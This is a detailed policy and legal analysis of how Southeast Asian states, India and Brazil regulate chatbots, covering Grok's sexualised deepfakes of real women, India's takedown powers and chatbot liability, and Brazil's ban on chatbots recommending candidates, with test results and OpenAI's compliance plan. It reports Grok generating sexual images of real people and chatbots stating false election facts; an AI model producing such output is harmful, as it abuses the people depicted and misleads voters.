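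The 65% and 3% figures do not show a fall, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted every sexualised image, including swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people. They have no data from before the January limits and say that they cannot tell whether the rate fell. X had argued that restricting images to subscribers would help it hold abusers accountable, yet nine users were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases in the Fontana study.

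In June 2026 WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's website. xAI removed the ones identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The Reuters reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results cannot show whether xAI kept a promise that applied only to the Philippines. Checking that would require testing from a Philippine connection.

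### Bargaining power and its cost

A national block of Grok offers little protection, since users abroad can still use it to undress a Malaysian woman in a photograph. The better argument for the blocks is that they put pressure on xAI to change the tool. In *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, Trajano (2026) stresses that the authorities presented the restrictions as conditional and corrective. Chew Han Ei, a policy researcher in Singapore quoted in Ang's *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (2026), argues that access to a tool becomes a legitimate policy question when its safeguards are not credible.

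Indonesia and Malaysia probably contributed to the change in Grok's safeguards, but several other governments were also demanding it. The limits of 14 January came four days after Indonesia's block. Britain's regulator had opened an investigation on 12 January, India had sent X a notice over the same images, and California was starting its own inquiry. Social Media Today credits the threat of regional bans in general, which seems about right. The Philippines had less influence because it acted after X had announced the main concession.

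The blocks also cut off Grok's other uses. An earlier study that Fontana and colleagues cite found that people on X mostly use Grok to get information, check facts or argue. In Fontana and colleagues' own sample, about one in 1,300 public conversations was a confirmed case of abuse. That sample dates from after the limits, and the rate in early January was surely much higher. A rate also understates harm that falls so heavily on the person depicted. Still, the three governments blocked a general-purpose chatbot over one function, which xAI could have switched off for users in their countries.

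Whether a government had first asked for that narrower remedy therefore matters a good deal. Malaysia had asked twice and received answers about a reporting tool, so its block is the easiest to defend. The Philippine block is the hardest to defend, because there was no recorded local case and the new limits were already public. The Manila Standard opinion column *PH's AI ban* (2026) accuses the government of bureaucratic overreach and neglect of the constitution, and the first charge is fair on these facts. Trajano is more sympathetic, but warns that separate national bans may push users to circumvent them or turn to less regulated services, and wants Southeast Asian states to agree on common minimum safeguards.

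A state that can obtain an image filter by blocking a chatbot could demand a political filter in the same way. In September 2026 the Philippines blocked the chat platform Discord because it had not offered the concrete commitments that the CICC wanted, and the agency apologised to affected users (Lamiel, *CICC blocks Discord, apologizes to affected users as agency awaits platform commitments*, 2026). The concern about political filters is plausible in Indonesia, where two civil society groups, SAFEnet and Remotivi, had recorded 127 restricted or removed social media items by 8 November 2026 and attributed 94 of them to requests from Komdigi, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026). The groups rely on voluntary reports, and the ministry says it cannot confirm the figure. The article's Chinese edition, *印尼社群內容下架的監測統計與通訊部的回應* (2026), adds that criticism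 of the president and criticism of officials were the two most common subjects. It also reports that Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled in September that the authorities must give notice before they cut off access. Komdigi is preparing a public notice mechanism but had announced no date for it by mid-November.

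## India's takedown powers and the legal status of chatbots

India objected to the same Grok images as Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines in January 2026, but it did not block the chatbot. Its IT ministry, MeitY, instead warned X that it could lose its safe harbour. X has that protection for Grok's output only if it is an intermediary for that output, and Indian law does not settle whether it is. The Information Technology Act of 2000 gives officials two ways to get material removed. Section 69A lets the government order a platform to block content. Section 79(3)(b) removes a platform's safe harbour if it ignores an official notice about unlawful content.

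### Orders under Section 69A

An order under Section 69A must rest on one of its listed grounds: India's sovereignty and integrity, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, or preventing incitement to certain offences connected with these. Defamation and obscenity are not on the list. If an intermediary disobeys an order, those responsible risk up to seven years in prison.

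Under the Blocking Rules of 2009, a ministry or state government sends a blocking request to a designated officer, who puts it before a committee of officials from the law, home and information ministries and the national computer emergency response team. The officer must make reasonable efforts to identify the person who posted the material or the intermediary that hosts it, and give them at least 48 hours to reply. If the committee recommends blocking, the IT ministry's top civil servant must approve the order. In an emergency the ministry can block first and consult the committee within 48 hours. A second committee reviews the orders every two months. No judge takes part, and the requests are confidential under the rules.

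The Supreme Court upheld this system in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the same judgment that struck down Section 66A, a law against "offensive" online messages. It accepted Section 69A because the grounds were narrow and the procedure had safeguards. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* lists the safeguards as written reasons, notice to the affected party and review by a committee.

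Platforms have had little success against such orders in court. Twitter (now X) challenged a series of them in 2022. The Karnataka High Court dismissed the case a year later and fined the company 5 million rupees, according to JURIST's *India state high court dismisses Twitter petition against central government blocking orders* (2023).

### Notices under Section 79(3)(b)

India's safe harbour, Section 79, protects intermediaries from liability for third-party information if they meet conditions that include due diligence. An intermediary loses this protection under Section 79(3)(b) if it does not quickly remove material from its service after learning, or being notified by the government, that someone is using the material for an unlawful act. Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules 2021 sets a deadline for removal, originally 36 hours. The material can be unlawful under any law in force, so a notice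 can cover far more than a Section 69A order.

Suppose a state police force thinks a post defames a minister. An authorised officer sends the platform a notice that identifies the post and the law it allegedly breaks. The platform can remove the post, or keep it up and lose its safe harbour for that post. A prosecutor or the minister would still have to bring a case and prove that the post was unlawful before the platform could be held liable. A platform that believed the post was lawful criticism could therefore ignore the notice and defend itself in court.

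Few companies would want to take that risk, partly because their staff share it. Large platforms must appoint a chief compliance officer in India who can face prosecution if the company fails in its duties. JURIST reported that in the Twitter dispute, the ministry listed criminal proceedings against that officer among the consequences of ignoring its orders.

The government widened the use of these notices in October 2023, when a MeitY memorandum told central ministries, state governments and police forces that they could send them. The home ministry then launched Sahyog (Hindi for "cooperation"), an online portal that connects the authorised agencies with intermediaries and internet providers. *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, traces the portal to a 2024 case in which the Delhi High Court noted the need for platforms to respond faster.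 SFLC.in learned through a freedom of information request that agencies had used Sahyog to send 179 requests to nine of the 66 intermediaries registered on it.

Since 15 November 2025, only senior officials can send a notice, generally joint secretaries in a ministry or police officers of at least deputy inspector general rank. The notice must name the legal provision and the unlawful act, and give the specific URL or other electronic location of the material. A top civil servant must review the notices every month. These changes address some of the criticism, but the person who posted the material still has no right to be heard before it is removed.

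| | Section 69A order | Section 79(3)(b) notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Central government, after a committee has examined the request | Senior officials in central ministries, state governments and police forces |
| Grounds | Those listed in the section | Breach of any law in force |
| Chance to reply first | At least 48 hours, except in emergencies | None required |
| Cost of ignoring it | Up to seven years in prison | Loss of safe harbour, and liability if a court finds the material unlawful |

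### X Corp v. Union of India

X challenged the second route in the Karnataka High Court on 5 March 2025, in a petition about notices against users' posts. Nagar (2025), in *Centre's safe harbour framework 'Sahyog' becoming a censorship apparatus?*, traces the dispute to Grok's answers about Indian politics, but X filed the petition two weeks before news broke that the ministry was asking about those answers. The case still matters for Grok because its outcome decides how easily officials can demand the removal of anything on X, including the chatbot's replies.

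X asked the court to declare that officials can issue blocking orders only under Section 69A, and that Sahyog and the government's use of Rule 3(1)(d) were unlawful. It mainly argued that officials who can block the same post by either route will choose the one without safeguards. X said the Supreme Court had ruled out this choice in *Shreya Singhal*.

That judgment is less clear than X suggested. The Supreme Court narrowed Section 79(3)(b), but it said that an intermediary must act on either a court order or a government notification, provided that the unlawful act relates to the grounds on which India's constitution permits limits on speech. The government can cite the reference to notifications. X can reply that the court never described a notification as a power to block, and would hardly have praised the safeguards of Section 69A if officials could avoid them.

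Solicitor General Tushar Mehta argued for the government that officers follow a statutory procedure and act only against unlawful information. According to SFLC.in, his examples of such information included "defaming the Nation" and "showing the Nation in a poor state". These examples help X's case more than the government's, because neither is a ground under Section 69A and much ordinary criticism of a government shows the nation in a poor state.

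Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025 in a 351-page judgment. He held that the constitution's guarantee of free speech belongs to citizens, so X, a foreign company, could not rely on it. He found the word "unlawful" clear enough because it refers to existing laws. He also held that *Shreya Singhal* did not control the case because the Supreme Court had interpreted 2011 rules that the government has since replaced.

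According to the legal database SCC Online, the judge described the Sahyog portal as a "digital post office" that carries messages between agencies and platforms, and held that only Section 69A gives the government binding power to block. *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal* (James, 2026) instead says the ruling treats Section 79(3)(b) as an independent source of authority for blocking orders. SCC Online's account seems closer to the legal form, and James's to the practical effect. A notice doesn't bind a platform, but a platform that ignores one may face prosecution.

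The weakest part of the judgment is its treatment of *Shreya Singhal*. The judge accepted that Sections 69A and 79 and the Blocking Rules had not changed since 2015, and new rules made by a ministry cannot change what the Supreme Court said the Act means. SFLC.in makes essentially this objection. It also criticises the judge for not addressing arguments by DigiPub, an association of 92 digital news publishers that had joined the case on X's side. DigiPub could speak for Indian citizens, so X being foreign did not defeat its argument.

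### X's figures and the stalled appeal

X appealed on 14 November 2025. It gave the court its compliance record for January to June 2025 to rebut the judge's view that it meant to disregard Indian law. Bar and Bench's *Complied with 91% of 29,118 takedown requests* reports that X received 29,118 removal requests from the Indian government and complied with 26,641, or 91.49%. That is about 160 requests a day, and X did not comply with about 14 of them.

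Plumber (2025), in *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*, reports that the total includes requests under Section 69A, so it is impossible to tell how many came by the disputed route. Plumber also reports that X told the court it had "actioned" the requests, which could mean hiding a post in India rather than deleting it. SFLC.in's number is much smaller because it covers only requests sent through the portal, which X had refused to join.

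The high compliance rate helps X rebut the accusation of lawlessness. It also shows that the notices are effective even against a company that considers many of them illegal. In its appeal, X said that police in several states and the railways ministry had used them against news reports, parody and lawful criticism of officials.

In March 2026 the High Court asked the central government to respond to the appeal. On 22 July the Supreme Court stayed the appeal, along with DigiPub's and two similar cases in Bombay, while it considered the government's request that it take over all four, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay High Court then adjourned its two cases, one brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra, without setting a new date, as Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog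 Portal Sine Die* reports.

The stay paused the legal challenges, but officials continued to issue takedown notices. Singh's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* reports that in August 2026 they were still using Section 79(3)(b) to remove posts by journalists, activists and political parties. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join Sahyog. The direction came in a public interest case about deepfakes.

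In October the Supreme Court discussed using the portal against child sexual abuse material and said it expected "much more" than Sahyog could currently do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). The remark does not decide whether the notices are lawful, but judges who want the portal to do more seem unlikely to abolish it.

### The 2024 advisory on AI models

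MeitY first tried to regulate chatbots after a row over Google's Gemini. In February 2024 a user asked it whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to *Under-testing AI models* (Sahay, 2024). A screenshot spread on X, and the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the model was violating Indian law.

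Days later, on 1 March, the ministry issued an advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). The ministry told "intermediaries or platforms" to ensure that AI models on their services did not let users share unlawful content, and that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. Anyone offering an "under-testing / unreliable" model to Indian users needed the government's explicit permission and had to label the model's output as possibly unreliable. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done.

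The advisory does not mention Gemini, but its timing suggests that Gemini's answer prompted it. The permission clause was so broad that a strict official could have called any chatbot unreliable, since they all make mistakes, and demanded that its developer seek a licence.

The ministry withdrew that demand within two weeks. Its replacement of 15 March dropped both prior approval and the report, according to the law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*. Neither version was binding, because an advisory is not a rule under Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains. Still, the ministry had taken a position on who is responsible. It addressed AI companies as intermediaries whose users might do something unlawful with a model, although Gemini itself had generated the answer that caused the row.

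### Grok's answers in March 2025

A year later Indian users found that Grok would swear back at them in Hindi and answer questions about Modi and the home minister, Amit Shah, with little deference. On 19 March 2025 government sources said the ministry was in touch with X and examining the abusive language, according to The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025). The ministry did not send a formal notice.

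Officials were unsure whom to send it to. According to The Wire's *Govt in touch with Elon Musk's X*, they were trying to determine who was responsible: the user who wrote the prompt, xAI, which created the model, or X, which made it available. One official complained that Grok's replies did not always show what the user had asked. The government also warned that it might act against users who put such questions to Grok. That would be a heavy-handed way to control a chatbot, since the user may only have asked for its opinion of a politician.

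ThePrint's *X may be held responsible for Grok generated content* quotes a government source who thought that, at first sight, X was responsible, but called this a personal opinion that lawyers still had to examine. The source promised a firm legal view soon. More than a year later, in July 2026, the government told parliament that the answer depended on what each service does.

The Wire, citing The Hindu, says that the officials' main concern was profanity, not the political content. The ministry would have had trouble using Section 69A against either, because profanity isn't one of the section's grounds and a chatbot's criticism of a minister is unlikely to threaten public order. A notice under Section 79(3)(b) would have been easier, since an officer could have cited any law on obscenity or defamation.

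### The January 2026 notice over images

The ministry had a much stronger case when users began using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women. On 2 January 2026 it sent a notice to X's chief compliance officer in India. According to the state broadcaster, News On AIR (2026), the ministry said people were misusing Grok to create and share obscene images of women, and that X was not meeting its obligations under the IT Act and Rules.

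The ministry ordered X to remove everything already generated or shared in violation of the law, preserve the evidence, and report within 72 hours, according to The Hitavada's *Govt directs X to remove vulgar, unlawful content*. It also ordered X to review Grok's technical safeguards. It reminded X that the Section 79 protections are "conditional upon strict observance of due diligence obligations" (LexisNexis, 2026). X obtained an extension to 7 January, according to LexisNexis' *Grok obscene AI content* (2026).

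Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* reports that X blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. These figures come from government sources, as does the claim that X "accepted its mistake". Even if the figures are exact, 3,500 items is very few compared with the millions of sexualised images that Grok made worldwide in those weeks.

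The ministry sent X a second notice because the company had promised action against offending users without explaining what would stop Grok from making such images, according to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*. Malaysia's regulator had the same complaint about X's replies at about the same time.

In the first notice, the government told X to remove posts and punish users, which fits the role of a host. It also told X to review Grok's safeguards, as a regulator might tell a manufacturer to do. X had reason to accept the role of host, because it comes with a safe harbour.

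### The February 2026 rules

A few weeks later, the ministry wrote the demand for safeguards into general law. The amended IT Rules, notified on 10 February and in force from 20 February, apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic audio, images or video that a computer has made or altered and that people could mistake for a real person or event. The definition leaves out text, so the new duties would have covered Grok's pictures but not its answers about Modi.

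According to Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function*, an intermediary must use automated tools or other technical measures to prevent users from creating or sharing illegal synthetic content. It must also label lawful synthetic content with traceable metadata and warn users about the penalties for misuse. An intermediary that neglects these duties loses its safe harbour.

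The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing other material. A platform now has three hours, instead of 36, to remove material after a court order or a government notice. The limit for complaints about nudity, sexual images or impersonation, including altered pictures, fell from 24 hours to two. The three-hour limit covers every kind of unlawful material. A company that receives 160 requests a day can't do much legal analysis of each in that time. It will usually be safest to remove a post before reviewing it, and the new rules do not make it any easier for the author to get the post back.

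The duty to prevent goes further than an ordinary takedown because a provider must now judge a request for a picture before the picture exists, and the standard can come from any law in force. Other companies' image tools have shown that providers can block requests to undress a real person. Deciding whether a satirical video of a minister would be unlawful is much harder, and a filter that must work within seconds will probably block a lot of lawful satire.

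### Whether a chatbot has a safe harbour to lose

The rules assume that the company behind an image generator can be an intermediary. Section 2(1)(w) of the Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or who provides any service with respect to that record.

A chatbot provider can make a reasonable case that it is an intermediary under the Information Technology Act. The user writes the request and the provider processes it on the user's behalf, which looks like a service with respect to a record. The Act counts search engines as intermediaries, and a search engine also assembles a page that did not exist before the user typed a query. The government's 2026 rules also support the provider, because they refer to preventing users from generating unlawful content, which implies that the user is the creator and the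 model is an instrument.

A practical argument also supports this reading. Rohit Kumar, a public policy consultant whom Nagar quotes, warns that no sensible developer would release a model if every bad answer led to a lawsuit. He would prefer a duty to test models and take precautions. A conditional safe harbour works in roughly this way, since it protects a company that takes the required care.

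The case against treating chatbot providers as intermediaries starts with the same definition, which Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026) argue concerns activities performed on records that already exist. A platform passes on a post that somebody has already written, whereas a chatbot's answer does not exist until the model produces it. Section 79 also protects only third-party information, and a company that merely transmits material does not qualify if it selects or modifies that material. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that a provider does much more than transmit, because it chooses the training data, the model's design, the filters and the guardrails.

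Indian courts have already denied the safe harbour to companies that play too active a role. In 2023 the Delhi High Court denied Google this protection for advertisements that infringed trademarks, because Google actively participated in its advertising business. In his ruling, Nagaprasanna similarly rejected the idea that algorithms are neutral and called them extensions of human judgment, for which a platform must answer. He was writing about algorithms that rank posts, but his reasoning applies more strongly to models that write them.

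The second argument is stronger for answers that a model composes from scratch. The wording of the 2026 rules does not change this, because a ministry cannot use its rules to expand a definition that parliament enacted. But when a user uploads a letter and asks for a copy with the spelling corrected, the content is still the user's, as are the prompts and documents that the service stores.

The government has taken a similar position. In July 2026 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, said in answer to a question from the MP Manish Tewari that whether an AI system is an intermediary depends on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh also favour a functional approach. The approach is sensible, but Prasada did not say whether a chatbot is an intermediary when it gives ordinary answers, which are what most people use these systems for.

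X hosts the Grok account's posts as it hosts everyone else's, but a related company, xAI, makes the model that writes them. If xAI were an unrelated developer running an account on X, the account's posts would clearly be third-party information. X will find that harder to argue about a chatbot that belongs to the same corporate group and is built into its app.

### What a Sahyog notice could do to an output

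A senior police officer might decide that a chatbot has defamed a state minister and send a notice through Sahyog. If the provider is an intermediary, the effect depends on where the answer appeared. If it was a public reply by Grok, the officer can give X the URL, and X has three hours to remove the reply or lose its legal protection for that post. X already handles thousands of such requests, and a machine-written post needs no special treatment.

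Rule 3(1)(d) now requires an officer to give the specific location of the material, but a private answer in a standalone chatbot has no such location. A screenshot does not supply one. The duty to use preventive technology does not help the officer either, because it does not cover text. Neither Section 79(3)(b) nor the rules provide for a demand that a chatbot stop discussing a minister, though a cautious provider might comply anyway.

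If the provider is the author, the officer's notice loses its main threat because the provider never had a safe harbour to take away. The provider would be exposed to liability from the first answer, although that doesn't make it guilty. Criminal defamation in India generally requires that the accused intended to harm a reputation, or knew or had reason to believe that the words would do so. A company that has never heard of the minister can deny that, but its denial is weaker once it has read the notice. The notice would therefore still give a provider a strong reason to suppress the claim, even with no safe harbour at stake.

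Treating chatbot providers as authors would also affect Section 69A. The section covers information "generated" in any computer resource, which fits a model's output well. But the government can direct its orders only to its own agencies or to an intermediary, and only to stop access "by the public", which may not cover a private conversation. If the chatbot company is not an intermediary, the government would have to order internet providers, which certainly are intermediaries, to block the service. Treating the company as an author would make it more responsible for the output, but could leave the government with only prosecution or a service block if the company refuses to cooperate.

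The ministry therefore has some reason to keep calling these companies intermediaries. It can keep influencing them through notices and due diligence, and a company that hopes to keep its safe harbour has a motive to cooperate even before a court has confirmed that protection. Tewari also asked whether the government would write separate rules for systems that create original material. Prasada replied that officials were still consulting and that any new rules would go through the usual legislative process.

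## Brazil's election rule against chatbots recommending candidates

Brazil's electoral court has regulated AI-generated text directly, while India's new duties on AI content cover only pictures, sound and video. Since March 2026, companies that offer chatbots in Brazil have had to stop them from telling people whom to vote for, even when a user asks. This is the clearest example of a democracy requiring chatbots to refuse a request. The rule's first test was the October 2026 general election, in which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ran for another term and his main opponent was Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

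### What the court banned and why

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them. The law requires it to issue detailed instructions by 5 March of each election year. Its instructions on campaigning for 2026 are in *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which the judges approved unanimously on 2 March.

A new paragraph, Article 28 § 1º-C, bars providers of online applications that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances. They also may not give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly. Two further clauses ban sexual or nude images of candidates and campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women. All of these bans apply even when a user requests the output.

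The paragraph makes a company that offers a chatbot responsible for its answers, so a court does not have to decide whether the company is the author or only a host, the question that has troubled India's ministry. The ban has no start or end date. A separate ban on publishing new AI-made images or voices of candidates runs only from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it.

The court holds chatbots to a stricter standard than people. Under the same resolution, the authorities can restrict what an identifiable voter says online only if it offends the honour or image of a candidate or party, or spreads facts that the voter knows to be false. The campaign rules do not cover private messages between people who agree to exchange them. A voter can therefore recommend a candidate in a private message or a public post, but a chatbot may not do so even when a user asks it to in private.

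In the court's brief explanation, Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, wrote that the ban should prevent "algorithmic interference" in the voter's decision. He wanted to leave campaigning in the "real world" freer because, in his view, algorithms and manipulation do not affect it. The court's president at the time, Cármen Lúcia, had warned in January that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the vote, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report. Nunes Marques cited no evidence that chatbots had swayed voters. Research has found political leanings in language models, which makes the concern reasonable but does not show that those leanings affect votes.

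The resolution sets no penalty for breaking § 1º-C, but it does for other abuses of AI. If a campaign breaks the rules on synthetic content, the provider must immediately remove the material or make the service unavailable. Providers also share liability if they leave up material that is "substantially equivalent" to something the court has ordered them to remove, which resembles Turkey's new duty on republication. Both measures apply only to published material, so neither covers a private answer in ChatGPT.

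### Seven chatbots in March and May

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) has tested chatbots against the rule several times. It ran the first round in March, before the TSE published the resolution, so the results, reported in *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026), serve as a baseline.

The researchers wrote nine prompts that a voter might type. One asked who the presidential candidates were, and another asked whom to vote for. Four asked for the best president, either overall or for crime, health or the economy. One asked for the best governor in each of five states. The last two asked whether Brazilian voting and the electoral courts were trustworthy. The researchers opened a new free account on each service and started a new conversation for each prompt so that earlier exchanges could not influence the answer.

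ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) covers the second round of testing, in May, about two months after the rule took effect. No court had yet interpreted the relevant paragraph when the researchers decided what to count as a violation, and they found its four verbs (rank, recommend, suggest, prioritise) unclear. They chose to count any ranking of candidates as prohibited, whatever criterion the chatbot had used.

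| Chatbot | Answers with a ranking, March | Answers with a ranking, May |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| All seven | 66% | about 78% |

These percentages seem to be based on only 11 answers per chatbot, the number the seven prompts about candidates would produce if the researchers asked the governor question once for each state. Claude's 17% is slightly off, since two answers out of 11 would be 18%. If so, the chatbots ranked candidates in 51 of 77 answers in March and 60 of 77 in May.

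Each answer is worth nine points, so the scores for ChatGPT and Perplexity changed by only one answer each. Claude and DeepSeek each changed by four answers, in opposite directions. Even those larger changes could be due to chance, because the researchers appear to have asked each chatbot each question only once per round.

Meta AI's change is too large to be chance, and it accounts for the whole increase in the share of answers that rank candidates. Among the other six chatbots, that share fell slightly, from 77% to 74%, so the rule seems to have had little effect on them in its first two months. In March, Meta AI systematically blocked political questions, although no Brazilian rule yet required it to. By May, when the law required a refusal, it ranked candidates in every answer. Meta presumably changed the product for reasons unrelated to the rule.

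In tests in April, six months before the vote, AFP reporters found that chatbots were still answering the question "who is the best candidate?" despite the ban, The Star reported.

### Whether a list in poll order is a ranking

The scores depend heavily on the decision to count every ranking. Perplexity scored 100% in March. When the researchers asked it whom to vote for, it replied that it did not endorse candidates, named the likely ones and summarised recent polls, in which Lula was slightly ahead. Any newspaper could lawfully print the same summary. Grok's answers are easier to classify as rankings. When asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, it listed candidates in order of poll standing, without indicating that the most popular candidate might not be the best.

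A chatbot cannot list the presidential candidates without putting one name first, and the total of 11 answers suggests that ITS Rio included the question of who is running in its count. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian research institution, which found that chatbots avoided recommending a vote but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both.

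Alphabetical order does not explain this, since it would put Flávio Bolsonaro first by either first name or surname. But Lula was the sitting president and led in polls, so a model that names the best-known candidate first would produce the same pattern. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) links to one poll in which he led by 39% to 30%. Caparroz notes that the order is not a sign of political preference, but the rule bans "prioritising" a candidate without mentioning motive. If that covers naming the front-runner first, almost every useful answer about the election was unlawful.

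A more sensible reading would count an ordered list as a ranking if the user asked who was best, and ignore the order if the user only asked who was running. That reading would lower ITS Rio's figures somewhat, though most of its questions asked for the best candidate.

The count also leaves out things that may matter more than order. Claude had the second-lowest score in March, but its answer about crime listed five politicians and their proposals, then warned of speeches promising "more licence to kill" and said analysts call this the "militia-isation" of politics. That comes closer to disfavouring the hard-line candidates than any list of names. Asked for the best president, ChatGPT offered Jair Bolsonaro as one of the figures in the race, although he was ineligible, as one of Gemini's answers noted. ITS Rio still recorded no hallucinations for ChatGPT.

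Its count did include other errors. Perplexity stated that Brazil had no presidential election in 2026, and DeepSeek listed Frente pela Vida, a civil society group, as a possible candidate. Only 12% of all answers linked to an official source such as the TSE's website, while 55% referred to the press or polls.

### The order to file compliance plans

Ordinance 463 of 27 July, issued by Nunes Marques, by then the court's president, requires large online services to file a plan explaining how they will comply with the election rules (TSE, 2026). It covers social networks, messaging services with open groups, and services that let users generate synthetic content with AI, if the company has more than five million monthly users in Brazil. The court can also ask smaller but influential services for a simplified plan. The TSE published the ordinance on 30 July and set a deadline of 16 August.

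A company that offers a chatbot must describe the technical safeguards that stop it from giving opinions on candidates, favouring them or recommending a vote. The company must also explain how it deals with attempts to get around the safeguards, how it prevents sexual images of candidates, and how it labels synthetic content. It must test its safeguards before and during the campaign. Companies can choose their technical means, but general promises are not enough. The court need not accept a company's own account of what it has done.

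The resolution's ban is absolute, while the ordinance uses expected results to monitor a company's diligence and does not require guarantees about matters beyond the company's reasonable control. The ordinance's approach is more realistic for a system whose answers vary, and it means that a chatbot can break the resolution while its provider complies with the ordinance.

A company that files no plan gets a notice and five working days to correct the failure. Until the company does, the TSE names it on the court's website and can demand the missing information directly. The company also cannot register to carry paid political content. The registration ban matters to a social network that sells election advertising but has no effect on a company that bans such advertising, as OpenAI does.

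The timetable also favoured the companies. The first round of voting was on 4 October, seven weeks after the deadline. Providers had at least ten working days to answer each of the court's requests for information and could get an extension. The court can order a technical audit, and parties and candidates can bring a case under the election law. The ordinance does not mention suspension, the harsher measure that Brazil's Supreme Court took against X in 2024.

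### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), which the company filed on the last day, shows how a provider turns the ban into product rules. It treats ChatGPT, including its web search, voice conversations, image generation and custom GPTs, as the main service covered.

OpenAI excludes other services or accepts only limited responsibility for them. If an outside app connected to ChatGPT displays a ranking of candidates, OpenAI considers the app's maker responsible. It takes the same view of companies that build chatbots on its models through its programming interface. It compares itself to a web host for ChatGPT Sites, a web publishing tool it launched in Brazil in July. This division of responsibility is reasonable up to a point, since OpenAI does not control what a customer adds. But a voter could get a recommendation from the same model through a shopping assistant or a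 news app, where the plan's safeguards would not necessarily apply.

OpenAI also argues that several duties do not apply to ChatGPT, such as proactively removing false election content and detecting coordinated fake accounts. It says ChatGPT is not a social network, even with shared links and public GPTs. The ordinance allows a company to explain why a duty does not fit its service. OpenAI's explanation is convincing for private conversations but weaker for ChatGPT Sites, where a user can publish campaign material for anyone to read.

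#### Court orders

Under Section 3 of the plan, electoral court judges can send orders through Kodex, an online portal for government requests, and OpenAI aims to respond by the deadline in the order. The order must be valid, concern something under OpenAI's control, and be specific enough in identifying the content, account, link, GPT, site or record.

A shared conversation meets these conditions, but a private answer does not. The public text of Section 3 describes no way to stop ChatGPT from repeating a false claim about a candidate in private conversations.

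Another question in the ordinance is how a provider would publish a correction and compare its reach with that of the original falsehood. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is not a public feed, so it would assess each order according to the service affected and the means available. A social network can show a correction to the people who saw a post. OpenAI might be able to do something similar for users who received a wrong answer, but it would have to search conversations to find them.

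OpenAI often cannot confirm that a complaint comes from the candidate it names, because the TSE keeps candidates' personal contact details confidential. Candidates who write from a verified party address go through the procedure for parties. Other candidates' complaints go through the ordinary reporting form, along with those of the general public.

#### Favouring candidates

In Section 6, OpenAI says it relies on several layers of safeguards rather than a single election filter. The first is its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under it, ChatGPT should have no political agenda, be objective where users expect objectivity, and not try to manipulate anyone's political views. The version OpenAI cites dates from December 2025, more than two months before the court adopted the rule.

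The second layer is its usage policies, which ban mass campaign messages, attempts to discourage voting, and campaign chatbots that talk to the public. These policies restrict what users do with ChatGPT, so they have little bearing on a voter who asks whom to choose. The remaining layers include training the model to refuse prohibited requests, automated checks on prompts and answers, and human review of flagged cases. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT should refuse to write messages urging a particular group of voters to support a candidate, but may summarise the election rules. OpenAI does not say how ChatGPT should answer a user who asks who the best candidate is, which is the question the Brazilian rule mainly addresses.

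OpenAI also cites its own test for political bias, which uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Another model grades the answers on whether ChatGPT dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as its own, covers the sides unequally or refuses without good reason. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of sampled ChatGPT answers showed signs of bias. ITS Rio's 91% is consistent with this estimate, because an answer can list candidates by poll standing without any of these faults. The test therefore provides very little evidence about compliance with the ban on ranking.

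The test may even discourage the refusals that Brazil's rule requires, because it counts an unjustified refusal to discuss politics as a fault. The Model Spec also discourages refusing a subject because it is politically sensitive. A refusal that Brazilian law requires is presumably justified, but the model would need information that the user was in Brazil and that the rule applied. A system instruction for Brazilian users could provide this, but the public version of Section 6 does not mention one.

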